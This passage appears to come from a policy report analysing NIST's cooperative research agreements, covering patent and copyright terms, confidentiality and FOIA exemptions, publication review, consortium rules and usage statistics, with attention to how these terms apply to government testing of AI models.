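- The company has broken an agreement to manufacture substantially in the United States.

The company can appeal within the government and then go to court. The power applies only if a laboratory employee helped make the invention and the laboratory gave the company the patent or an exclusive licence. If a company's staff invent something alone, the government can use it but cannot invoke this provision to make the company share it with a competitor.

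As of 2009, the Los Alamos manager knew of no case in which an Energy Department laboratory had forced a company to grant a licence. Outsiders had asked NIH to do so, but NIH found that none of the requests merited further action. These accounts are old, but they fit the wording of the law, which makes the power hard to use.

The manufacturing rule had more effect, because companies had to accept it before they got a licence. The Los Alamos manager said the rule could prevent a deal with a foreign company, and had never seen the Energy Department waive it. NIH was more flexible. It gave a waiver to a company whose only approved drug factory was in Europe, after the company agreed to build its next plant for the American market in the United States.

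The health and safety condition is the one that could matter for AI. Suppose NIST's staff invent a good way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, and the developer they are working with takes an exclusive licence and uses the method only in its own products, so competitors' customers go without it. The government could argue that this leaves a safety need unmet, but the developer could reply that competitors have adequate methods of their own, and the invention might no longer be useful by the time an appeal was decided. NIST would do better to negotiate a narrow field of use for the licence at the start.

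### Copyright in reports and software

Patent rights depend on who had the idea, while copyright depends on who wrote the work. Under the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (2020), works of the US government have no copyright protection in the United States, apart from a narrow exception for certain authors, but the government can receive a copyright that someone else transfers to it.

NIST applies this rule in its 2018 form. If a NIST employee writes a report or a testing program, it has no US copyright, and a competitor who obtains a copy may reuse it freely. NIST may still own the copyright abroad. If the company's staff write it alone, the company can hold the copyright, but it must include a copyright notice in any publication and acknowledge NIST's contribution. The government also gets a permanent free licence to copy, adapt and distribute the work for its own purposes.

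The copyright status of joint work is less clear. NIST's form treats data that both sides prepare together as having no US copyright. The copyright statute's ban covers only works "of the United States Government", and it's not obvious that this includes a program that a company's engineers helped write. A company that signed the form would still have trouble claiming copyright in such a program later. But it can claim copyright in "identifiable portions" of a joint publication if its own staff wrote them, so it has a reason to keep the authors' contributions separate.

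DualChem, for example, is a set of chemistry questions from Scale and the institute. If Scale signed the standard terms, it can own the copyright in questions its staff wrote alone, with government specialists only advising. Any questions a NIST chemist co-wrote would have no US copyright under the form.

Government work has this status because its author is a federal employee. This could cause problems at NIST, which says it had 2,430 guest researchers in fiscal 2025. A guest paid by a university is not a federal employee and might own what they write. NIST's form avoids this by allowing only NIST employees on NIST's side of the project team.

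Contractor-run laboratories can license copyright in their software because their scientists are not federal employees. The model CRADA from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California (LBNL, 2018) counts copyright as intellectual property and defines software separately. Los Alamos could charge for software copyrights as part of a licence, whereas NIH, whose scientists are civil servants, had none to offer. Whether government-run laboratories should also be able to license software copyrights is an open policy question, and a National Academies (2021) report on digital products from federal laboratories has a chapter on it.

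### The duty to exchange data

Under NIST's form, the parties "agree to exchange all CRADA Data", and each may use the data for its own purposes, subject to its other obligations under the agreement. CRADA data means all recorded information first produced in the work, including software. In an AI test, this would cover the prompts NIST's staff wrote for the project, the model's answers, the scores and the programs that calculated them. A test NIST had finished before the agreement began would not be CRADA data.

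So the company would get the new test questions. Both sides may want this if the aim is to fix the model, but the developer can also train on the questions, which would make the next score a less reliable measure of the model's ability. NIST could prepare its most sensitive questions outside the agreement, or negotiate an exception.

The clause could also surprise the company. If a developer trains a special version of its model for the project, for instance one without the usual refusals, the new weights are recorded information first produced in the work. Read literally, the form would require the developer to give NIST a copy. Data that the company creates alone, at its own research facilities, can count as its proprietary information, which NIST may use only for the purposes in the research plan. That limits what NIST could do with the weights, but doesn't clearly excuse the developer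 from handing them over. A careful lawyer would ask for an exception in the form's appendix for changes.

### The consortium alternative

NIST chose nearly the opposite terms for its AI consortium. The consortium began work in January 2024 and is separate from NIST's agreements with individual developers. Under the original template, members gave up patents and copyright in the joint work and declined the licence option. NIST promised in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) that the work would be "open and transparent".

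NIST still uses terms like these. In its 2026 sample agreement for its food-measurement group, the *FNS Consortium CRADA*, the members state that they don't intend to invent anything. If they invent something anyway, they dedicate it to the public domain, where anyone can use it for free. They also promise not to claim or enforce copyright in what they write for the project.

Congress requires laboratories to ensure that collaborators have a licence option, so NIST cannot omit it. Each member therefore acknowledges that NIST has offered the option and "affirmatively declines" it. Members also grant the government a licence to use anything they invent alone. This licence keeps the agreement in line with the exchange that Congress described, though it seems redundant for an invention that is free to all.

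Members keep everything they owned beforehand and whatever they create independently. The arrangement has a gap, however, because NIST can pay outside contractors to do some of the research, and a different law gives those contractors the right to own what their employees invent. A contractor could therefore patent something that the members would have had to give away.

The AI consortium's terms may have changed. NIST announced the consortium's relaunch on May 29, 2026, two days after the notice for the food group, and has since sent amended CRADAs to the original members, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. NIST gives the consortium template only to qualifying applicants. The short gap between the two announcements makes it plausible that the current terms still include the public-domain clause, but doesn't prove it.

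### What the two models reward

The two-party CRADA rewards a company for turning a result into a product, as Congress intended in 1986. The public gets a product that might not otherwise exist, but the company gets a temporary monopoly on something that government scientists helped to invent.

The consortium rewards companies that benefit when everyone uses the same method. NIST's plans for the AI group include draft standards for testing and common templates for documenting models. A standard is worth little if one member can charge the others for following it. The model's weakness is that members have a strong reason to keep their best ideas out of the joint work, since they give away what they invent there and own only what they invent elsewhere.

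Safety tests fit the consortium's terms better in this respect. A developer already has a strong reason to find out whether its model is dangerous, and doesn't need a monopoly on the test as well. If NIST's staff invent a better test or safeguard, the public gains most when every developer can use it. But a developer might refuse to bring in its most advanced safeguards, the ones NIST would most like to examine, if it had to give up any improvements the project produced.

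A company could also sign a two-party CRADA and decline the licence option, as consortium members do, while keeping its rights in what its own staff invent. NIST can't require a company to decline, because the option belongs to the collaborator. But in the 2018 form the option applies only to patents and patent applications, and the owner of an invention generally has no duty to apply for a patent. If NIST's staff invented a safeguard alone, NIST could apparently publish it instead of patenting it, after giving the company 30 days to review the text. The company might object that Congress promised it an option on the invention itself, whether or not NIST files for a patent, and the wording of the statute gives that objection some support.

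## What must the laboratory keep confidential, and for how long?

Under a CRADA, the laboratory must not disclose the company's own trade secrets or confidential business information, with no time limit. It may also choose to withhold results of the joint work, normally for up to five years. Both rules are in section 3710a(c)(7), and summaries often merge them.

NIST's web page on CRADAs says that the information a company provides and the information a project generates "may be protected from disclosure for up to five years". This is wrong for the company's information, whose protection is mandatory and has no end date. A company that relied on the page would think the law protected its secrets less than it does.

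The U.S. Code prohibits the laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtains from a collaborator. Protection for results is optional. If a result would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had a company supplied it, the laboratory's director may provide "appropriate protections". That wording leaves room for a compromise, such as publishing a summary and withholding the details.

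The five years run from the date the information was developed, so protection can end on different dates for different results. If a three-year project began on March 1, 2027, a result from the first day could stay protected until March 1, 2032, and one from the last day until the end of February 2035. Once a result's protection ends, the laboratory doesn't have to publish it, but can no longer use this rule to refuse a FOIA request for it. If a report also contains the company's secrets, the laboratory would have to remove those and release the rest.

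### The nautical charts case

Congress added both rules in 1989. The conference report on the bill said that companies had declined CRADAs mainly because of the threat of disclosure under FOIA.

The difference between the rules mattered a few years later in a dispute over nautical charts. In August 1994 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which like NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, signed a CRADA with BSB Electronic Charts to produce an electronic charting system. NOAA had already made 202 digital scans of its charts, and after signing, its staff and BSB's made another 21 together. DeLorme, a map publisher that had wanted to be NOAA's partner, requested all the scans under FOIA. In *DeLorme Publishing Co. v. National Oceanic & Atmospheric Administration* (Hornby, 1996), a federal judge in Maine ruled that NOAA could withhold them for five years.

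NOAA asked for permanent protection for the 21 later scans, arguing that it had obtained them from BSB because BSB helped make them. The judge disagreed, ruling that the presence of BSB's staff alone did not make the government's scans the company's information. A company therefore can't get permanent secrecy for joint results just by sending its employees to work beside the government's.

In other respects the ruling favoured secrecy. The 202 earlier scans qualified because NOAA made them in anticipation of a CRADA, even though it had not yet signed one. DeLorme objected that feeding charts into a scanner was a mechanical task, not research and development. Hornby replied that the scanning was one step in developing a new product, and that it didn't matter whether DeLorme did the same thing routinely. By this reasoning, the results of a routine test could qualify if the test was part of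 a larger research project.

The judge also refused to defer to NOAA's interpretation of the law, because more than a dozen agencies had implemented the same law and might each read it differently. NIST could expect a court to refuse to defer to its interpretation for the same reason.

### What NIST promises in its standard form

NIST's 2018 form protects the company's "proprietary information", defined as confidential scientific, business or financial information that the company provides to NIST and developed "exclusively at private expense". The statute has no condition about who paid for the information, so a technique that a company developed partly with a federal grant might be protected by the statute but not by the form.

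The definition has six exceptions. Information is not proprietary if:

- NIST already had it before the company provided it.
- It is public, or becomes public through no fault of NIST.
- NIST receives it from someone else who has no duty to keep it confidential.
- The company gives it to someone else without requiring confidentiality.
- NIST discloses it independently with the company's prior written approval.
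- NIST develops it independently, without referring to what the company disclosed.

A company could easily trigger the fourth exception by accident, for example by describing a new method to a customer who hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement. The sixth can cause arguments, because NIST's researchers may have had a similar idea before the company told them about its own.

The company must put a notice on all the proprietary information it delivers, and should give NIST only as much as the research plan requires. NIST's form doesn't cover what happens if the company forgets the notice. NETL's definition of proprietary information requires marking, so an unmarked document isn't proprietary under its terms. But the statute doesn't require marking, so the company could still argue that the laboratory must not disclose the document.

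NIST can use proprietary information only for the purposes in the research plan. If a developer explains its confidential safeguards so that NIST can test them, NIST cannot use that explanation to write general guidance for the industry unless the plan includes that purpose.

NIST also promises its "best efforts" to keep the information confidential, but does not guarantee it. The form lists no security measures, such as encryption or access logs, so a company that planned to hand over a model's weights would presumably want to add them in the appendix for changes. NIST is not liable if it decides, after consulting the company, that it cannot lawfully withhold something, or if a court orders the release. Under the form, other disputes go to the people who signed it, and either side can end the agreement if they can't settle the matter, though this would do little for a company whose secrets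 had already been disclosed. The duty of confidentiality survives the end of the agreement and has no expiry date, as one would expect from the statute.

### Promises about results

The 2018 form has no clause that protects joint results. NIST could still use its power to withhold them, but it does not promise the company that it will. NIST's *CRADA Template* (2015) has no such promise either, but it excluded proprietary information from the data the parties had to exchange. The 2018 form does not have that exclusion.

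Signed agreements can go further. A 2016 CRADA between NIST and Ligado Networks, a telecommunications company, had a clause exempting "Protected Results" from disclosure under FOIA. Either Ligado negotiated for that clause or NIST was using different terms at the time.

In the sample agreement for the food-measurement consortium, NIST agrees not to disclose certain results for five years without the member's written permission. The promise covers results that NIST generated, that relate specifically to what the member contributed, and that would have been confidential if they had come from a company. The agreement therefore requires NIST to withhold results that the statute only permits it to withhold. NIST still plans to publish the group's results together, with a code in place of each member's name.

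### What happens when someone files a FOIA request

An agency that refuses a FOIA request has to show that an exemption applies, and if the requester sues, the court decides the question afresh. Exemption 4 is the obvious one for a company's secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4*, the federal appeals court in Washington defines trade secrets narrowly under this exemption, and other business information qualifies only if it was "obtained from a person". That term includes companies but not the US government.

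For decades, courts generally asked whether releasing information that a company had been required to submit would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual stores received from the food stamp programme. Under the new test, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

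Lower courts have been fairly generous about what counts as an assurance of confidentiality. According to *We Are Beginning to See Effects of High Court FOIA Ruling* (2020), an early survey by the law firm Covington, courts have found an assurance where an agency used a secure portal to transfer documents. But a court in California decided that information was not confidential because the government had given no assurance. A collaborator that has signed NIST's form is in a strong position because NIST promises confidentiality in writing.

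"Commercial" also has a broad meaning. In *Besson v. United States Department of Commerce*, Mehta (2020) cited a 1987 appeals court ruling that reports on the operation of nuclear power plants were commercial because news of health and safety problems could affect the business of the utilities that owned the plants. A company could make a similar argument about a report that its AI model was unsafe.

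Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute either leaves the agency no discretion or sets particular criteria for withholding. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes section 3710a(c), citing two trial court decisions, the charts case and a 2002 case about NIH. The department lists appeals court decisions where they exist, so apparently no appeals court has ruled on whether the section qualifies.

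The requesters in these two cases also never disputed that section 3710a qualifies, nor did the requester in a later case about experiments on dogs. Courts have therefore accepted the point without hearing anyone argue against it. Such an argument would probably fail, because the rule on company secrets bans disclosure outright, and the rule on results sets criteria and expressly allows an exemption from FOIA.

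For a company's own secrets, Exemption 3 adds little to Exemption 4. Kollar-Kotelly (2002) treated the two as having the same reach in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. National Institutes of Health*. A health advocacy group had asked what royalties NIH received on its inventions, to judge whether taxpayers were getting a fair return. NIH wrote to 491 licensees, and 153 of the 164 that replied objected to the release. The group argued that negotiated royalty rates did not come from the companies alone. The judge found that the rates did come from the companies for the purposes of Exemption 4, because each licensee had to propose a rate first.

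Exemption 3 is essential for keeping results confidential. Exemption 4 doesn't normally apply to findings that NIST's own staff produce, because NIST has not obtained them from anyone outside the government.

It's less clear how courts would now decide which results are confidential. Hornby mainly asked what harm disclosure would do, which was the test before 2019. A court today would presumably ask whether companies customarily keep such information private. But the Supreme Court also asked whether the owner actually kept it private, and a company can't have kept private something the government produced. A court might instead look at how the company treats similar results of its own.

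The 30-year option is also open to challenge because Congress created it in 2021 without citing the FOIA provision that contains Exemption 3. The Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 3* notes that, under a requirement Congress added in 2009, later statutes must specifically cite that provision to qualify for the exemption. An agency could answer that the option only extends a protection that has existed since 1989, but a requester would have a reasonable argument that Exemption 3 no longer applies after the first five years.

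### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions generally let an agency withhold information but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, removes most of that choice for business secrets. A federal employee who discloses them without legal authority can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose their job. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the Act covers at least as much information as Exemption 4. Companies cannot sue under the Act itself, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their information.

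The Act also covers what employees learn about a company's secret processes from a government examination, so a NIST scientist shouldn't assume a finding is safe to share just because NIST produced it. But the Act allows disclosures that the law authorises, and FOIA authorises the release of anything no exemption covers.

### Who else in government can see the material

Congress did not define "disclosed", so the statute leaves it unclear whether NIST may show a company's secrets to another agency. NIST's form is stricter because it forbids giving them to any other "person" or "entity" without the company's written consent, unless the law requires it. Another agency is presumably an "entity". The AI institute worked on DualChem with specialists from other parts of government, so it has reason to get this consent at the start.

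NIST would also need consent to use contractors, because its form allows only NIST employees on its side of the project team. The food consortium's members give that consent in advance and accept that NIST is not responsible for any loss that results from a contractor's use of their information. This poses little risk to them because they agree not to exchange any proprietary information with NIST. An AI developer that shared secrets would be taking a bigger risk, especially as the Trade Secrets Act applies mainly to federal employees.

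The form does not stop NIST's employees from talking to Congress or using their rights as whistleblowers. They can report violations of law, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within an agency. FOIA's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold information from Congress either. A NIST scientist who believed that managers were hiding a dangerous test result could report it to Congress or an inspector general despite a confidentiality clause.

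Going to a newspaper would be riskier. Federal law generally does not protect employees who make public what a statute specifically forbids them to disclose, and the ban on disclosing a collaborator's secrets appears to be that kind of prohibition. The rule on results permits secrecy but does not require it, so an employee who revealed a result that contained no company secrets would have a better defence.

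### The stand-alone non-disclosure agreement

A company that isn't ready for a CRADA can use NIST's *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information* (2016). It has the same six exceptions and whistleblower protection but gives the company less in most other respects.

The agreement covers what the company discloses within one year, and NIST's duty to take reasonable care of each item ends three years after NIST receives it. A separate paragraph requires NIST to "keep the information confidential", and the three-year limit doesn't mention that paragraph. A company could argue that this second duty continues after three years, although NIST probably intended it to end then too.

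Marking matters more under this agreement than under the CRADA form. NIST must protect a document only if the company has identified it as confidential. If the company explains something in a meeting, it must send a written summary marked "confidential" within 30 days. The agreement names the NIST employees who will receive the information, and they can use it only for evaluation or internal experiments.

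A company that has signed only this agreement isn't a party to a CRADA, so the statute's permanent ban on disclosure does not apply. The company would have to rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, which have no three-year limit. The Supreme Court's wording suggests that the assurance of privacy outlasts the contractual duty, since the Court referred to the assurance under which the owner *provided* the information, but a requester might argue that the two ended together.

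### Is the agreement itself public?

NIST has no general duty to publish its CRADAs, but anyone can request one under FOIA. NIST's form lets either party disclose a project's title but treats the company's team, its contributions and the whole research plan as proprietary business information. In a consortium, NIST can also publish the members' names.

David Besson challenged this secrecy in court without a lawyer. In May 2018 he had requested NIST's CRADA with Ligado, which concerned the effect of mobile network signals on GPS. NIST released it the next month but removed the statement of work, Ligado's contributions and the names of its employees.

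In August 2020 Judge Mehta ordered NIST to release the names, including those of Ligado's signatory and its lead scientist. NIST had argued that competitors could learn about Ligado's technology from the names and might try to recruit the team, but it had no evidence that the names were secret or commercially sensitive. The judge let NIST withhold details of Ligado's financial contribution and the list of equipment it had provided. Ligado had kept this information private, and the judge accepted that the company had given it to NIST under an *implied* assurance of confidentiality.

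NIST could not justify withholding the whole statement of work, because Ligado had admitted that parts of it might already be public. NIST then released everything except three sentences. A second opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Besson v. United States Department of Commerce*, allowed NIST to withhold those sentences. Judge Mehta issued it in May 2021, three years after the request.

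So a requester can expect to get most of a NIST CRADA's standard terms, and the names of the people involved, but probably not all of the research plan. Besson accepted that the statement of work came from Ligado. Another requester could argue that NIST wrote part of it, in which case Exemption 4 might not cover that part.

NIST might also have a better case for withholding names from an AI agreement. Mehta saw nothing controversial or newsworthy about the Ligado project, so he saw little reason to fear that its staff would be harassed. But the dog experiments case suggests that controversy can also strengthen the argument for release. According to the Department of Justice's *White Coat Waste Project v. VA* (2020), the Department of Veterans Affairs had to name its lead researchers because the public interest outweighed their privacy. The court did let the VA withhold the title of one project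 under a CRADA, because the title would have revealed a new way of treating a disease.

Other agencies also release CRADAs with parts removed. The U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command (2020) took three weeks to answer a request for its active CRADA with the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin. It sent 35 pages of records with portions withheld.

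## Who decides what is published?

Under NIST's standard CRADA, each side decides what to publish about the joint work, but must first give the other side 30 days to check the draft for confidential information and for inventions that nobody has yet tried to patent. Neither side can stop a paper just because it dislikes the conclusions, but a company that claims confidentiality broadly enough may get much the same result.

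### The 30-day review

Under NIST's 2018 form, the review covers any paper, abstract or other public disclosure about CRADA data or a CRADA invention, which would include a blog post or a conference talk. Both NIST and the company must follow the rule. A developer that wanted to quote a joint result on the day it released a model would have to show NIST the text a month earlier or persuade NIST to reply sooner.

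The review is meant to ensure that a draft doesn't "inadvertently" contain proprietary information, which NIST has a duty to keep confidential, or "unprotected patentable information". NIST explains in its FAQ that anyone who discloses an invention before filing for a patent loses the chance of foreign patents and has only a year left to file in the United States.

The company can review a draft but has no right to approve it. Elsewhere, the form requires "written consent", for example before anyone discloses the company's proprietary information or transfers the agreement, but it does not require consent here. The word "inadvertently" also suggests that the review is meant to catch mistakes. NIST does not have to answer the company's comments on NIST's methods or print the company's objections.

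Under NIST's *Cooperative Research & Development Agreement* (2009), the parties were "encouraged to make publicly available the results of their research". By 2015 NIST had dropped this encouragement but kept the 30-day review, and the agreement did not state what the review was for until NIST added the two purposes in 2018. A company therefore has narrower grounds for objecting to a paper than it did in 2015, but NIST's scientists can no longer cite a sentence in the agreement that supports publishing.

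Suppose NIST's scientists test a developer's safeguard against questions about chemical weapons and find that it fails more often than the developer expected. They send the developer a draft paper on May 3, 2027. The developer replies on May 24 with three objections: one paragraph explains how the safeguard works using a document the developer had marked as proprietary, another describes a filtering method the two teams invented together, and the developer thinks the conclusion is too harsh. NIST deletes the first paragraph. The developer files a patent application on the joint invention on May 31, so the second paragraph can stay. The scientists reread their conclusion and don't change it. The 30-day review period ends on June 2, and they submit the paper the next day.

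If the patent application had not been ready, NIST's form does not specify how much longer the scientists would have had to wait. The National Cancer Institute typically allows another 30 days for filing, which in this example would end on July 2.

An invention that the developer made alone could cause a longer delay. Each side must promptly tell the other about its inventions, and the recipient can't pass that disclosure on until someone applies for a patent or the parties confirm in writing that they don't want one. But the owner has no duty to apply, so under a literal reading of the form, a developer that neither applied nor gave up its claim could indefinitely keep NIST from describing the invention.

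### How confidentiality can work like a veto

NIST may not disclose a company's proprietary information without written consent, so the company has a veto over its release. The veto's scope depends on what counts as proprietary, and in an AI test a company could claim that much of the material does. If the company runs NIST's questions on its own servers and sends back the answers, it might claim the answers as data it created alone. It might also argue that a test score reveals an ability it has not yet announced. The company could even dispute publication of the method, because NIST treats the research plan as proprietary business information and any good paper has to explain what the researchers did.

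Some of these claims are weak. In the nautical charts case, the judge refused to treat the government's scans as the company's information just because the company's staff had helped make them. The same reasoning should protect scores that NIST's staff calculated.

Even a company's weak claim that information is confidential can keep it out of a paper. A scientist who thinks the claim is probably wrong may not want to risk prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act, while the company risks very little by making it. The easy compromise is to delete the disputed details, but the paper may then no longer support its conclusion.

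NIAID, the federal institute for research on infectious diseases, made the veto explicit in an undated agreement on whooping cough vaccines. One side, apparently NIAID, promised not to submit any article from the joint research until the other had approved it. The other side could refuse only if it "reasonably" determined that the article contained confidential information. The agreement was stricter than NIST's form in requiring approval, but it let the side that wanted to publish argue that a refusal was unreasonable. NIST's form has no test of reasonableness for a company's claims.

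The US Public Health Service has a model CRADA for NIH, the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It does not treat information about "potential hazards or cautionary warnings" as confidential if the information is connected with the production, handling or use of whatever the parties are studying. A drug company therefore can't use the confidentiality clause to suppress a warning about its drug.

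None of the six exceptions in NIST's form does this. With a similar exception for AI, NIST could warn the public that a model gives useful help with making a toxin, even if the developer would rather keep that secret. By signing, the developer would agree in advance that such a finding was not confidential, so the statute's ban on disclosure should not apply to it either. The exception would need careful drafting, because a detailed account of the weakness could help someone exploit it.

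### In a consortium, NIST publishes first

NIST has much more control over publication in its consortia. In the sample agreement for the food-measurement group, NIST plans to publish all the members' results together. Until then, members may not disclose any results, including their own, outside the consortium. They have at least 30 days to review the joint publication, but only to check it for proprietary information. After the joint publication, a member can publish its own results if it cites the consortium. NIST used the same sequence in the original template for its AI consortium, so it was not a special precaution for AI.

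Members have to wait for NIST before they announce results. This stops a member from announcing a flattering result before anyone can compare it with the others, but NIST has set itself no deadline. A member that found a serious problem early would need NIST's agreement to tell the public. Members sit on a steering committee that discusses the research plan, but NIST's manager has the final say.

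In one respect, though, the members have more power than a company that signs the 2018 form. The five-year secrecy promise in the food group's agreement expressly lets them stop NIST from publishing some of its own findings.

NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, avoids most of these problems. Under its template, the parties exchange no proprietary information and plan to produce a public guide, so there is no review before publication. This suits vendors whose products are already on sale, but it would not suit a developer with an unreleased model, because the model itself is confidential.

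### Publication at other laboratories

NIH protects its right to publish more explicitly than NIST does. NIH (2007) stated in its model CRADA for material transfers that it "may publish or otherwise publicly disclose the results of the research". A company that has supplied confidential information gets 30 days to check the draft for it. The National Cancer Institute also tells companies that its CRADAs preserve NIH's right to publish.

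NIH also treats openness as a condition for signing. According to NIH's *PHS Cooperative Research and Development Agreement Procedures* (2021), a CRADA is inappropriate if it compromises the agency's mission by creating "more than minimal constraints on research freedom and communication". NIH staff can cite this rule when a company asks for too much control. Both sides must still make reasonable efforts to keep CRADA data confidential until someone publishes it or files a related patent application.

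NETL, the Energy Department laboratory, relies on marking instead of a review. Both sides have unlimited rights in any information that neither has marked as proprietary or protected. Each side can mark only the results that its own employees produced, so a company can't mark NETL's findings. If the company marks its own results, NETL has to keep them confidential for an agreed period of up to five years.

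The Navy's standard agreement has an article called "Agreement to Confer Prior to Publication or Public Disclosure of Information", according to the Department of the Navy's technology transfer handbook (2018). A duty to confer does not normally require either side to get the other's consent. The Navy also offers its laboratories a pre-approved alternative to this article.

### No duty, no deadline and no referee

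NIST's 2018 form does not require anyone to publish and sets no deadline for publishing. If NIST's scientists never write a paper, there is nothing to review, and the public may never learn that they had findings. The 2009 form at least required the parties to exchange interim and final reports on an agreed schedule, but NIST had dropped that rule by 2015.

Other agencies ask for slightly more. Under the Public Health Service's model CRADA, the parties exchange final reports within four months of the end of the agreement, and the reports must list any publications. At NETL, the parties must produce an initial abstract suitable for public release and a final report, and NETL passes both to the Energy Department's office for scientific information. The abstract should at least let the public learn that the project exists, although it can't reveal what the researchers later found. NIST and a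 company are free to go further and write a publication date into their research plan.

Under the 2018 form, a dispute between NIST and the company about a paper goes to the people who signed the agreement: the company's representative and NIST's chief counsel, the director of the NIST laboratory unit doing the work, and the director of NIST's Technology Partnerships Office. They must reach a joint decision. If they can't, either side may terminate the agreement immediately.

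Tests continue during the dispute, with the unit's director in charge of the work. But this hardly lets the director publish something the company says is secret, because NIST must still keep it confidential.

The rules on proprietary information and the 30-day review still apply after termination, but the dispute procedure does not. Neither the company nor NIST can therefore settle a dispute over publication just by ending the agreement: the company still can't block the paper, and NIST still faces any confidentiality claim. The parties could go to court, but most AI models would be out of date long before the case ended.

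NETL encourages a company with a complaint to contact the lab's technology transfer ombudsman, an official who tries to resolve such disputes. If that fails, the parties must go to a mediator they both accept. Mediators normally cannot impose a decision, but someone outside the project would at least have examined whether the company's claim was reasonable. For AI tests, it would help to name a mediator with a security clearance and some technical knowledge before any dispute arises.

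### What a company may say about NIST

Under the 2018 form, neither side may use the other's name on an advertisement, product or service related to the CRADA, or imply that the other endorses its products. This ban continues after the agreement ends. A developer therefore could not advertise a model as "tested by NIST", even if NIST had tested it.

A factual reference to NIST in a research paper is different from an advertisement, and the form sometimes requires the company to acknowledge NIST's contribution. It is less clear whether a press release counts as an advertisement. Scale named the institute when it announced DualChem, so if it had signed the standard terms, NIST presumably either agreed to this or did not consider the announcement an advertisement. NETL's form is clearer because it requires written approval before anyone uses a party's name in promotional activity, including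 press releases.

In 2009, NIST also required its own reports to include a disclaimer stating that NIST had done the work under a CRADA with the company, and that the company could not use the report as advertising or imply an endorsement. NIST later dropped this requirement from the form. The requirement would be worth restoring for AI tests, because readers of a favourable report should know that the developer was NIST's research partner.

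The rules on what consortium members can say publicly have become stricter. NCCoE members can use a short, prepared text about their participation without asking, and can refer to NCCoE's public reports if they don't imply an endorsement. In the AI consortium, the amended CRADA now restricts members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed paragraph similar to NCCoE's text, according to NIST's AI Consortium FAQs. In it, the member announces that it is collaborating with NIST on AI measurement, and adds that NIST neither evaluates commercial products in the consortium nor endorses them.

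Members must also send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance, and can reshare social media posts about the work only if NIST was the original source. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved text.

The rule is broader than a ban on false endorsements needs to be. Read literally, it would stop a member from complaining in public that the consortium was slow or had ignored an important risk. It is also hard to reconcile with the usual consortium terms, under which members can eventually publish their own results and must mention the consortium when they do. If the AI consortium follows the food group's terms, members may have little room to negotiate, because under those terms NIST can end the agreement of any member that does not sign an amendment in time.

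### Openness and delay

NIST says in its FAQ that it "emphasizes publication of its research results" because American industry needs open access to its technical information. But it accepts that a partner may need time to gain a competitive advantage from its investment in the joint work, so NIST's lead scientist on a project can agree to protect results for up to a year. A longer delay, up to the statutory five years, is for "extraordinary cases" and requires the laboratory director's approval and a finding that the delay would be in the public interest.

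This policy is more open than the law requires, since the law does not limit the five years to extraordinary cases. But NIST does not seem to apply the policy uniformly, because members of the food consortium get the full five years as a standard term.

Both reasons make sense for a new alloy. The company gets a head start in return for its investment, and its competitors can read about the results a year later. The reasons apply less well to a safety test. A developer doesn't need a competitive advantage from a finding that its model can help make a weapon. It may need time to fix the problem before attackers read about it, but that justifies a delay only until the fix is ready, which would probably take weeks or months. After a full year, the model might no longer be in use, and other developers whose models have the same weakness would have lost a year in which they could have fixed it.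 For such findings, NIST's preference for publication should count for more than its reason for delay.

These clauses may not govern tests of the most advanced models. In a March slide presentation, NIST (2026) listed "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as a feature of the institute's memoranda of understanding, including those with frontier developers. It listed CRADAs separately, with partners such as Scale and universities. A memorandum could contain the CRADA form's publication rules, stricter ones, or none.

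## How have these agreements worked in practice?

Federal laboratories have thousands of CRADAs in force, but there is little evidence about what the agreements achieve. Official statistics mostly count agreements, including many that few people would call joint research. A handful of economists have tried to measure the effects on companies. The best evidence on other effects comes from a few large or bitterly disputed projects.

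### How many there are

The latest government-wide figures are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2020. In NIST's *Federal Laboratory Technology Transfer, Fiscal Year 2020* (2022), 11 agencies reported 13,271 active CRADAs, 19% more than in 2016. The Department of Defense had more than half of them (6,962), followed by the Department of Commerce (2,014) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (1,587). The number of new agreements fell by 22% over the same period, to 3,937, so agencies were presumably keeping agreements open for longer. NIST compiles these figures from the agencies' own reports and has not published a newer summary, according to *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, a 2026 report from the National Science Foundation's statistics office.

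Only 8,144 of the 13,271 CRADAs were "traditional" ones, meaning formal agreements to do research together. The total also includes special versions that agencies use to hand over materials or provide technical assistance.

NIST had 2,620 active CRADAs in fiscal 2024, including 1,212 new ones, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025). That count includes calibrations, in which NIST checks a customer's measuring instrument, and accreditations, in which NIST certifies that a private testing laboratory is competent. NIST's Technology Partnerships Office reports far fewer CRADAs. Its *2023 TPO Snapshot* lists 137 new ones for fiscal 2023, compared with the department's 1,853. If calibrations and accreditations account for the whole difference, they made up more than nine in ten of the new CRADAs the department counted that year.

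The office's count, which reached 234 in fiscal 2025, is therefore a better guide to how much joint research NIST starts in a year. The larger count can also overstate the success of Congress's preference for small firms. Small businesses took part in 791 of the 1,212 new agreements in 2024, but many of them may only have wanted an instrument calibrated.

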